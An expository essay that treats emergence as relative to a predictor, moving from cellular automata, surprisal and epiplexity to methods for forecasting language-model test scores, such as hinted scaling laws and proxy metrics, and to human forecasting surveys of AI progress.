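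The company then asks for a robot that clears litter at night. This time the engineer develops the control program by simulated evolution, generating many programs, keeping those that do best and varying them. In tests the robot picks up 72% of the litter, but the engineer cannot explain how it does so in terms of its sensors and motors. This is an example of "unsurprising surprise", in which the engineer remains amazed, but within known bounds. Ronald and Sipper put neural networks in the same class. An observer may know every connection and weight in a network and still be unable to say how it will classify a new image without doing the full calculation.

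Surprising surprise goes beyond those bounds. In another of Ronald and Sipper's scenarios, a face scanner recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at the entrance to city hall. The engineer discovers that the lighting is different but cannot explain the failure in terms of the network's weights, and can only retrain the network on site. Ronald and Sipper write that this kind of surprise is almost always nasty in engineering.

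A system can surprise its engineer without surprising the customer, or the other way round. The time a program takes to evolve a way of packing a pallet may vary widely, but anybody can inspect the result. A program that shares traffic among web servers may be soundly designed and still perform very badly at peak load. To guard against such failures, Ronald and Sipper recommend a strict pre-launch review of the testing of any product containing a technology that passes the emergence test.

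They also expect emergence to subside as engineers gain experience, which weakens the recommendation. An engineer who has installed twenty face scanners may no longer find them remarkable, but the twenty-first entrance may still have unfamiliar lighting. If the review depends on the engineer's amazement, familiarity will reduce scrutiny without reducing the risk. A record of how wrong earlier forecasts were would be a better trigger.

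### Degrees of emergence

Paul Hovda suggested measuring the gap by how much simulation is needed to derive a fact, rather than by how anyone feels about it. Emergence then comes in degrees, and a fact that takes more simulation to derive is more emergent. In the Game of Life, the measure is how much of the derivation consists of applying the rule step by step. As far as anyone knows, the derivation for the R pentomino requires applying the rule for all 1,103 steps.

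The blinker shows why the answer depends on which methods are allowed. Someone who may only apply the rule has to work through a million steps to learn how the blinker will look at the end, while someone who may also use mathematical induction needs only two steps and a short general argument. The logician Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that a stronger system of reasoning can make some proofs enormously shorter.

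This is awkward for Bedau, who wanted weak emergence to be independent of observers. We would expect it on the relative view, because a predictor's methods are part of its description. Hovda left open how much emergence depends on the predictor. He suggested that if some algorithm captures everything human reasoning can do, then some facts about the Game of Life are maximally emergent for humans, though perhaps not for other reasoners.

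### Measuring surprise in bits

Hovda's degrees measure the work that a prediction takes. To measure how wrong a predictor was, researchers often use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to what happened:

*s*(*x*) = −log₂ *P*(*x*)

An outcome with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprisal, one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The bits add up over a series of events. If the predictor's probabilities are correct, the average surprisal is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. The loss in a language model's scaling law is normally the average surprisal over the pieces of text the model has to predict. Unlike the Brier score, surprisal has no upper limit, and it is infinite for a forecaster who was certain of the wrong outcome.

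Surprisal can also quantify Ronald and Sipper's categories, although they did not use it. Suppose the engineer gives the scanner a 98.5% chance of being right about each face. Each success then carries about 0.02 bits of surprise and each failure about 6.06 bits. If the forecast is accurate, the average is 0.985 × 0.02 + 0.015 × 6.06, or about 0.11 bits per face. This is unsurprising surprise, because it is what the engineer's probabilities imply. At city hall, where the scanner is right 2.3% of the time, the average with the same forecast is about 5.92 bits, more than fifty times as much.

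A single surprise is weak evidence against a predictor, because events given a 1% chance should happen about once in every hundred such forecasts. A bad predictor's average surprise is well above what its own probabilities imply.

### One string, three predictors

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and three predictors try to forecast the string one bit at a time. All three know the generator's program.

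| Predictor | Knows the seed | Computing power | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | A laptop | 0 bits |
| Outsider | No | Any realistic computer | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Unlimited outsider | No | Unlimited | About 256 bits |

The owner runs the program and reads the string. The ordinary outsider can do no better than guess, so each bit of output carries about one bit of surprise. The unlimited outsider runs the program on all 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, roughly 10⁷⁷ of them, and rules out each seed whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far. After about 256 bits, only one seed is likely to be left, and it determines the rest of the string. The ordinary outsider could therefore predict the string in principle but not in practice.

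The middle row uses the cryptographic definition of a secure generator: no program that runs in a reasonable time (bounded by a fixed power of the seed's length) can distinguish the output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this definition exactly when no such program can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. People rely every day on generators believed to be secure, but nobody has proved that any secure generator exists.

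Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) derive a lower limit on surprise from this definition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Suppose a fast forecaster saves at least 20 bits on some strings, meaning it gives each of them at least 2²⁰ times the probability that pure guessing would. Since probabilities add up to one, it can do this for at most one in 2²⁰ possible strings, or about one in a million. A string of coin flips would almost never be among them. If the generator's strings were among them noticeably more often, the forecaster could be used to tell the generator from coin flips, which no fast test can do if the generator is secure.

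Adding up this argument over savings of every size shows that the average surprise is at least

*n* − 2 − *n*ε

where *n* is the number of output bits and ε is the largest advantage that the generator allows any fast test. If ε is small enough to ignore, the outsider's surprise over a million bits is within about two bits of the maximum.

An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows the same two limits, missing information and missing computing power, on a smaller scale. They trained neural networks to predict the result of running Wolfram's rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, but hid up to five cells of the starting row. With *h* cells hidden there are 2^*h* possible starting rows, so the lowest average surprise any predictor could achieve was about *h* bits. The networks reached that level, but only with computing power that grew exponentially with *h*.

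### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity, the measure behind Berenstain's account of structure, is a poor guide to which patterns a predictor with limited computing power can find in data. The million bits from the generator are highly compressible by this measure, but no realistic observer could find any pattern in them without the seed.

Finzi and colleagues therefore define structure for an observer with a time limit *T*. Among all the forecasting programs that finish within the limit, they choose the program *P* that makes this sum as small as possible:

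|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average surprise that remains when the program forecasts the data *X*. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and the remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy. Because a longer program adds to the total, a forecaster gains nothing by storing random details.

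Coin flips have almost no epiplexity and the maximum entropy, since a very short program that assigns equal odds does as well as any other. The repeating string 010101… has very little of either. The output of a secure generator looks like coin flips to an observer without the seed. English text has much more structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues compared text, chess games and small images at the same computing budget. The text had the most epiplexity, while over 99% of the information in the images was random, such as exact pixel values.

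Nobody can search through all possible programs, so these figures are estimates from training neural networks. The simplest method measures the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss never falls, the network has found only noise. If it falls at once and then stays level, the data had a simple pattern. A long, steady fall means the network kept finding more to learn. This method typically gives figures several times larger than a more rigorous one, but the two usually rank datasets in a similar order. Comparisons between datasets are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

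Three of Wolfram's automata show the possible combinations. The networks' input was a row of 64 cells, and their task was to predict the row 48 steps later.

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite colour to the cell diagonally above it to the left. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, so each cell has the colour that the cell 48 places to its left had at the start. The networks learned this quickly, leaving little entropy and little epiplexity. They made no progress with rule 30, so the entropy was at its maximum and the epiplexity was close to zero. With rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, which gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

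The result for rule 30 again depends on the predictor. A laptop with the rule can compute the final row exactly with 3,072 simple look-ups (64 × 48). Networks that had to learn from examples and produce the row without writing out the rows in between could not predict it.

### A definition of emergence for two observers

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to define a kind of emergence that involves two observers, one with far more computing time than the other. Let Φ be one step of a process, Φᵏ the result of *k* steps, and *X* the starting state. Let *S*₁ be the epiplexity for the weaker observer and *S*₂ for the stronger one. The process is emergent if, as the system gets larger,

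*S*₁(Φ(*X*) | *X*) − *S*₂(Φ(*X*) | *X*) stays within a fixed limit, but

*S*₁(Φᵏ(*X*) | *X*) − *S*₂(Φᵏ(*X*) | *X*) grows without limit.

The vertical bar means that both observers know the starting state. They find about the same amount of structure in a single step, but over many steps the weaker observer finds more and more structure that the stronger one does not need.

The weaker observer needs the longer program because it has less time to compute. In the Game of Life, the stronger observer repeats the rule, which takes a few lines of code and a lot of time. The weaker observer doesn't have time to run all those steps, so its best option is to recognise gliders, blinkers and other patterns, and to learn how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Including this knowledge makes the program longer but saves time.

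Similarly, a short chess program that searched every possible game would play perfectly, but it would need an astronomical amount of computing. AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level with far less, using a neural network with tens of millions of adjustable numbers.

This definition fills a gap in the structural view of emergence by specifying for whom a large-scale description is useful. For example, someone who can run every step of the Game of Life doesn't need the word "glider" to predict how it will unfold.

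They tested the idea on rule 54, which also produces gliders. Networks of various sizes had to predict a row of cells 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly, while others, which the researchers call looped, wrote out intermediate rows first. The looped networks went through two, four, eight or 16 stages, and only those with 16 stages of four steps each did better than the direct networks.

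At small computing budgets, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with the budget, presumably as they learned to recognise more patterns and collisions. Beyond a certain budget, the 16-stage networks suddenly did better, and both the epiplexity and the sum of epiplexity and remaining surprise dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly, so they no longer needed information about gliders.

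The experiment fits the definition but can't establish that rule 54 satisfies it, because the definition concerns what happens as a system grows without limit and the experiment used one size of row. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life satisfies it either. They expect a proof to be difficult, because small changes to the rule can destroy the gliders and everything else of interest. Assuming secure cryptography is possible, they did prove that some data has epiplexity that keeps growing with its length, but the guaranteed growth is very slow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length. They also describe the sudden drop as unusual. With natural data, they expect observers with more computing power to find more structure, at any budget likely to be available.

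### The same predictor and two questions

Whether a predictor is surprised also depends on what it has to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. Small errors in the starting point grow about 2.7-fold in each Lyapunov time. The model received each starting coordinate to a precision of 10 bits, or about one part in a thousand, and had to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times later. By then a tiny error would have grown about 10¹³-fold if the system's states were not bounded.

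The model could not predict where the system would be at a given moment, and it did no better with the starting point than without it. But it did learn a reasonable approximation of how often the system visits each region, a distribution shaped like a butterfly. A claim that something is unpredictable should therefore specify what is being predicted as well as who is predicting it.

### Does ignorance make everything emergent?

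The obvious objection to the relative view is that it counts too many things as emergent. Someone who knows nothing about kettles cannot predict that the water will boil, but nobody would call boiling emergent for that reason. Kim (2009) argues in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible* that a failure to predict something may reveal more about people's cognitive powers than about the thing itself. A claim about what somebody fails to foresee also does not capture what the early emergentists meant, which was that life and mind were new features of the world with causal powers of their own.

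Kim is right about what the early emergentists meant, but suspects that their stronger idea is incoherent. It requires the parts to completely determine a property that cannot be deduced from them even in principle. The relative view avoids this problem by making a weaker claim.

This view can also avoid trivial cases. Ronald and colleagues require the observer to know the system's design, which excludes a person who knows nothing about kettles. Other versions can include that person as long as they describe the predictor explicitly. "Boiling is emergent for someone who has never seen a kettle" is true but unimportant, while "This string is unpredictable for every realistic computer without the seed" matters a great deal to a bank. The two statements have the same form but differ in importance because they name different predictors.

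Once the predictor is specified, whether it would be surprised is a matter of fact. In the same way, a passenger walking through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 205 relative to the track, and anyone can check both figures. Anyone can also compare a forecaster's probabilities with what happened, whatever they think of the word "emergent". People can agree on whether a particular predictor was wrong and still disagree about which predictor matters for a decision, such as whether to approve a safety case.

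Vega and Nowzari (2025) report in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that several researchers think specifying the observer settles what counts as emergent, but they themselves regard "emergence" and "swarm" as ultimately subjective. One of their examples is a show in which hundreds of drones form the picture of a bird. Engineers tend to call this a swarm because the drones coordinate successfully, while biologists tend not to, because they care about how the coordination arises.

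Vega and Nowzari also describe six machines moving around a circle. Any two observers with the same data will get the same numbers for the machines' average speed and how nearly circular their formation is. But observers cannot see what controls the machines, and the positions alone do not show whether the machines are reacting to each other or following a script. This is a good reason for the description to include what the observer knows as well as what the observer sees. Doing so does not make the answer subjective, because two people who know about the same script will make the same forecast of where the machines go next, even if they disagree about whether "swarm" is the right word.

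A more serious difficulty is that claims about every predictor of a certain kind are hard to prove. We can test whether a particular program fails to predict a behaviour by running it and comparing its forecasts with what happens. But to show that no program within a given computing budget could have done better, we would have to rule out programs that nobody has written, and the short cut for rule 90 shows how easily people can overlook one. Even the claim that no realistic computer can predict a secure generator rests on an unproved assumption, though cryptographers have tried hard to refute it without success. For AI models, we don't have even a well-tested assumption of that kind. A developer can show that particular forecasters failed to foresee a behaviour, but has no comparable grounds for saying that every forecaster within a given computing budget would have failed.

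## Who can forecast the abilities of larger AI models

Nobody can test every possible forecaster, but researchers can easily compare several who tried to predict the same result. Many such comparisons are possible with language models because researchers train families of models that differ mainly in size and give them the same tests. Forecasters usually try to predict a large model's score from measurements of smaller ones. For the same model and test, some methods miss by 20 percentage points or more while others come within three.

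### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pointed out that developers could forecast a large model's loss quite well without knowing which specific abilities it would have. Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could forecast it simply by extending the smaller models' scores. Arithmetic was one of their examples. This definition assumes a forecaster who knows only the smaller models' scores and continues the curve.

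Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The score stays near zero and then jumps, even though accuracy on each step improves steadily.

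This is a good reason to doubt that anything abrupt happened inside the models. But the jump still matters to anyone who cares about the final score. A break-in that needs ten correct steps in a row does no damage if the attacker gets stuck after seven, so a developer worried about break-ins has to forecast the score for completing all ten.

Smoother measurements don't always make test scores predictable. On a multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Suppose that, as models grow, the probability of the right option rises from 20% to 30% to 40%, while the probability of one wrong option goes from 15% to 35% to 25%. The model is then right, wrong and right again. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which covers five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests, identifies this as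 the main reason such scores are harder to forecast than loss. A forecaster has to know how the probabilities of both the right answer and particular wrong answers will change.

The dispute combined two questions: whether a score rises suddenly, and whether anyone could have forecast the rise. People can predict some sudden changes, such as water boiling, and may fail to predict a gradual rise if the scores are too noisy to extrapolate. Answering both questions would not show whether the network has formed a more efficient internal description of its task, which is what Krakauer and colleagues mean by emergence.

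### How often test scores follow a simple curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined another group's published results on 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) predictable, too few for forecasters to treat the rest as exceptions. They counted a task as predictable if its score followed a nearly straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On each of the others, the score fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

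The trends also depended on the text used to measure the loss. Some of the models were trained on C4 and others on RedPajama, two large text collections. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage, both groups followed the same curve when researchers measured their loss on C4. When researchers measured it on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, which tests whether a model can answer questions in a conversation about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better with one measuring text and the C4 models with the other. The models and their test scores stayed the same, so a forecaster's choice of measuring text could change which training data seemed more promising.

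Lourie and colleagues then compared results on ten tasks that a second group had also used, and they show three where the two groups' trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's, perhaps because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the second group's results showed no trend because its models' losses were too close together. The first group's models covered a wider range of losses, and their results did show a trend.

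The 39% figure is the share of tasks in one project whose results fitted one kind of curve. It does not show that nobody could have predicted the other 28. Lourie and colleagues classed a flat stretch followed by a steep climb as irregular, but a forecaster with a better method might predict the climb.

Researchers can also miss a trend because they tuned their models too little. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small models with many different hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. With four combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law for the loss. With 16 the law was too faint to estimate, with 64 it was clear but the estimate was imprecise, and with 256 the estimate was accurate. Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. About 8%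 of combinations came close to the best loss in a model with 4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 28% at 134 million. These results concern loss, not test scores, but they show that two teams with the same theory and different budgets could disagree about whether a trend exists.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic about forecasting test scores. They report that if developers keep the ratio of training text to model size fixed, a simple power law links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy. But van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, point out that this approach uses only models that already score above chance. It can't forecast an ability that none of the small models show, which is the case that started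 the dispute.

### Making a test easier by degrees

Van Adrichem and colleagues studied the case where every small model scores close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. They gave the models hints, measured how much each hint helped, and used those results to forecast a larger model's score without hints. The hint level *H* is zero for the original test and rises as the hints give more help.

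They used three kinds of hint. Suppose the problem is to find how many rolls a baker has left after making twelve trays of six and selling 50. The worked solution, without its final answer, is "Twelve trays of six rolls make 72 rolls. Subtract the 50 sold."

- Truncation shows the model the beginning of the solution. At *H* = 0.5 the model sees "Twelve trays of six rolls make" and has to continue from there.
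- Masking shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. At *H* = 0.5 half of the words are missing, so the model might see "Twelve ___ of ___ rolls make ___ ___. Subtract ___ 50 ___."
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each word as the weaker model writes it.

Logits are the raw scores that a language model gives to every possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Logit mixing adds the two models' scores together:

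*s* = *z*(model) + *H* × *z*(teacher)

Suppose the weaker model gives "72" a score of 1 and "18" a score of 2, while the teacher gives them 4 and 0. Without a hint, the weaker model ranks "18" higher. At *H* = 0.5 the totals are 3 for "72" and 2 for "18", so the mixture ranks the right answer, "72", higher. If the weaker model had given "18" a score of 5, the same hint would not have been enough. The amount of help a model needs therefore gives some information about how close it was to the right answer.

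A hint helps forecasters only if it separates models that look equally incapable without it. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried replacing the model's answer with the correct one at random, with probability *H*. A model whose own accuracy is *a* then scores *H* + (1 − *H*)*a*, so every model with *a* = 0 scores *H*, however close it was to solving the problem. They proved that no forecaster can gain anything from hints of this type, since the hinted scores can be calculated from the ordinary ones.

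### The joint formula

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers therefore fitted one formula to both:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

Here *C* is the base-10 logarithm of either the computing power used in training or the number of parameters. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *A* and *L* are the upper and lower ends of the fitted curve, and the forecast never falls below *F*. The three β values determine where the curve rises and how much weight each kind of help gets.

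An example with invented numbers shows how this can reveal a trend that doesn't appear in ordinary scores. Let *L* = 0, *A* = 1, *F* = 2%, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 4. Suppose the sum inside the brackets is −6 for a small model without hints. The curve gives 0.2%, so the model scores 2%, the floor. A model trained with ten times the computing power has a sum of −4, for which the curve gives 1.8%, so it also scores 2%, and nobody could tell from these scores that the larger model had improved.

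With a hint at *H* = 1, the sums rise by 4, to −2 and 0, and the scores are 12% and 50%. The scores are now far enough apart to show that a tenfold increase in computing power adds 2 to the sum. A model with a thousand times the computing power of the small one would have a sum without hints of −6 + 3 × 2 = 0, so its forecast score is 50%. In practice, researchers need many more measurements to estimate all six numbers.

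The same formula predicts that performance will stay flat and then climb. By Wei's definition, the resulting ability would be emergent, because the smaller models lacked it and it couldn't have been predicted from their ordinary scores. Someone with the hinted scores could still forecast roughly when it would appear.

### One score and several forecasters

The most detailed test used Delphi, a series of open models from the Marin Community, a group that develops AI models in public. Training each model took between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations involved in training. Before the largest run, the group registered a forecast of its final loss, based on models that used 300 times less computing power. According to the group's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the result.

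The largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was much harder to forecast. It solved 25.9% of them, while every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved 0.5% to 2%. The forecasts below are all of the largest model's score.

| Method | What the forecaster measured | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scaling law | Scores of models up to 10²⁰ FLOP | 13 too low |
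| Standard scaling law | Scores of models up to 10²² FLOP | 12 too low |
| Two-step law | Loss on worked solutions, then scores, for smaller Delphi models only | 16 to 24, with forecasts near zero |
| Hinted law with a teacher | Scores with and without hints, up to 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 or less |

The standard forecaster would have expected a score of about 13%, but the actual score was twice as high. Even with a hundred times more computing power for the smaller models, this forecaster would have been almost as surprised. The hinted forecaster would have expected roughly the right score using only models trained with a thousandth of the final computing power.

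Whether the standard law forecasts too high or too low depends on which models it is fitted to. Van Adrichem and colleagues report forecasts that were too low when they fitted the law to models of up to 10²⁰ or 10²² FLOP, but in their chart of a fit to just the three smallest models, they describe the standard forecast as too high. Both can be true because, when all the scores are near zero, very different S-shaped curves fit them almost equally well, and small chance variations in the data determine which one the fitting program selects. In the worst case, a standard law fitted to two models from the Qwen2.5 family forecast a score close to 100% for the family's largest model on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. The true score was 12%, an error of 88 points. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts, from the same two models, was off by three points.

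A developer therefore cannot correct the standard law by adding a safety margin in one direction. The margin would also have to be very large, since the median error was 21 points for standard laws, compared with 4.3 for hinted ones. These figures cover Delphi and several families of released models on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

Some of that advantage comes from the choice of cases. In the main comparison, hinting beat the standard law in 17 of 19 forecasts, but the comparison included only combinations of model family and test in which some models scored zero and others scored above zero. These are the right cases for studying emergence, but a standard law is also likely to do worst on them.

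Outside information can improve the two-step law, which first forecasts the loss on worked solutions and then converts that loss into a test score. The conversion can't be learned from small Delphi models alone, because they all score close to zero. The Marin Community instead learned it from other groups' models that were already good at the test. When van Adrichem and colleagues added eleven such models, the conversion became accurate, but small errors in the forecast loss still produced large errors in the score. Developers building a model more capable than any public one would have no stronger models to learn the conversion from.

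### What the hinted forecaster needs

Hinting needs a family of comparable small models, with several training runs at each size because random differences between runs can hide the trend. Delphi is the only one of the five families that its developers trained specifically for studying scale with a single recipe. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the smaller Delphi models, starting each from different random numbers. With these copies, the teacher method had an average error of 3.3 points across nine sets of smaller models, compared with 10.2 points using only the original run at each size. An outside reviewer who can query a company's finished model doesn't have the smaller models or extra copies needed for this method.

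The forecaster also needs worked solutions. GSM8K comes with them, but for the other two tests the researchers obtained solutions from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which were far stronger than the models they studied. They kept a question from Humanity's Last Exam only if one of these three could produce a correct solution. A developer training the strongest model in the world can't get solutions from a stronger one, and for some tasks no human expert knows the solution either.

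The teacher is another difficulty. For Delphi, the researchers used a small Llama model that could see the worked solution, and it worked well partly because both models divided text into the same tokens. Most other families divide text differently, so for those the researchers used a larger member of the same family as the teacher. They describe the resulting forecasts as poor. A leading developer's situation is closer to this than to the Delphi case. Some of these larger teachers also explicitly mentioned the "hint" in their answers.

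Masking and truncation don't need a teacher, but they help only if the model can use what it reads. Delphi models below 10²² FLOP solved at most 12% of the problems even when truncation gave them the entire solution except the answer. For forecasts covering more than a tenfold increase in computing power, masking alone gave estimates that were much too low, and truncation alone gave estimates that were much too high. Averaging the two worked well because their errors partly cancelled, but the errors may not cancel on another test.

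All these forecasts concern models that already existed. The researchers hid the larger models' scores when fitting each law, but they chose the shape of the formula after looking at how accuracy varied across the model families. The Marin Community's loss forecast is stronger evidence in this respect because the group registered it before anyone knew the result. GSM8K performance at 10²³ FLOP could in principle have been predicted from the small models, but in practice a forecaster would have needed the hinting method, the solutions, the teacher and the extra runs before the large run ended, and no one is known to have had them all.

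A safety case about cyberattacks can partly meet the requirement for solutions, because testers who build a capture-the-flag exercise know how to solve it. They could give a model the first part of a successful attack and see whether it can finish. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this for tests in which a model acts over many steps, but have not tried it. It could also save money, since they estimate that one attempt by a leading model at a large cyberattack simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000. The method would suit attacks that people already understand, but would help little with the new kinds that Goemans and colleagues leave to monitoring, because nobody has a solution to turn into hints.

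Hints can also distinguish models that all look incapable. The researchers took seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. One hinted attempt per problem recovered this order about as well as five ordinary attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, ranking seven models by average accuracy and ranking them by whether any of 50 attempts succeeded gave almost unrelated orders. An attacker who can try 50 times cares about the second ranking, so a forecast of what a model can do should state how many attempts it allows.

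### Forecasts from richer measurements

Hinting works because it extracts more information from each small model than a single test score does. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, take a related approach but don't have the model solve anything. They show it an expert's solution one token at a time and record, for example, how highly it ranked the token the expert used next. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the crucial step highly. From these measurements, taken early in training, they forecast test accuracy at up to 18 times the computing power, with about half the error of existing methods.

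Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 models from six families on tests they had not used to choose the measurements, although in each trial they had used about 60% of the models to make that choice. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For loss on ordinary web text, it was only 0.36, so a forecaster who relied on general loss would have been much more surprised by which models reasoned well. They used other AI models as their experts and did not remove wrong solutions, so the method may tolerate some mistakes. But it still needs a person or model with a reasonable idea of how to do the task.

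Another option is to learn from many earlier training runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on 144 public runs and the models' scores on 66 tasks at various points in each run. The network takes the first 20% of a new run as input and forecasts the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law, even though that law used the true future loss. The network also did well on a model with a different architecture and on tasks outside its training data. Its 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of the results, so they were only slightly too narrow.

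Unlike the hinted law, this predictor forecasts how a training run will continue, so a developer has to start the run first. A team could use it during training to forecast a dangerous ability, but not to decide beforehand whether to buy the computers. It is also weaker on some tasks than its average suggests. On BoolQ, its error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always guessing the average score from past runs.

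Few forecasters carefully check their stated uncertainty. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* reports a simulation in which conventional 95% ranges for a scaling law contained all the results for larger models at once only 61% of the time. The usual formulas assume that the fitted curve has the right shape and that errors are well behaved, and these assumptions are most likely to fail beyond the measured range. A reviewer who sees a narrow range around an extrapolated score should therefore ask how often such ranges have contained the actual results in the past.

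Even an accurate forecast of a new model's abilities can go out of date as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of openly available models. For each level of computing power, they estimated a score that 98% of models would not exceed after post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one. They based these estimates on models from one period and checked them against models from the next.

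On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, more of the newer models scored above the boundary, and it kept rising. Forecasts of mathematical ability from computing power alone would have become less accurate over time, while the same method remained reliable for tests that depend more on knowledge. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new training recipe could raise the other boundaries. They propose refitting a boundary when an unexpected number of models score above it.

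### How well people have forecast AI tests

Human forecasters usually have to predict the best score that any AI system will reach by a certain date. This is a broader question than scaling laws are used to answer, because forecasters must allow for new methods, new spending and companies' decisions about what to publish. They can also use information that no formula includes, such as rumours about the next model.

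In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of their near-term questions had answers. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated it most. A good record on other subjects was therefore a poor guide to who would be least surprised by AI.

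Forecasts in a more recent survey were more accurate. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores AI models would reach on five tests by the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
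|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert, were very close to the results a year later, even though some of the starting scores soon went out of date. Those scores went out of date because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best result to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

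The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, the test most relevant to a safety case about cyberattacks. The median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points, and the actual gain was 47. Epoch AI suggests, based on the reasons some participants gave, that many assumed the exercises would be hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny. Even a perfect scaling law would not have prevented that second mistake, because it was about how companies behave.

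The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The surprisals are about 0.7, 0.6 and 1.7 bits. They total 3.1 bits, slightly worse than the 3 bits from giving every question a 50% chance. Three questions are too few to rank forecasters. On the weapons question, many participants argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to someone with only basic training, and participants had not expected models to become that useful to novices so soon.

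## Who can forecast how an AI model will behave

A model that could write a convincing scam email may refuse almost every request for one. A developer whose safety case relies on those refusals therefore needs to forecast how the model will behave, as well as what it is capable of. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets out what such a forecast has to specify. The forecast is about a measurable property of the outcome, such as whether an answer is correct or safe, rather than the model's exact words. It may cover a single answer or an average over millions, and a model already in use or one that nobody has trained yet. The forecaster can be the model itself.

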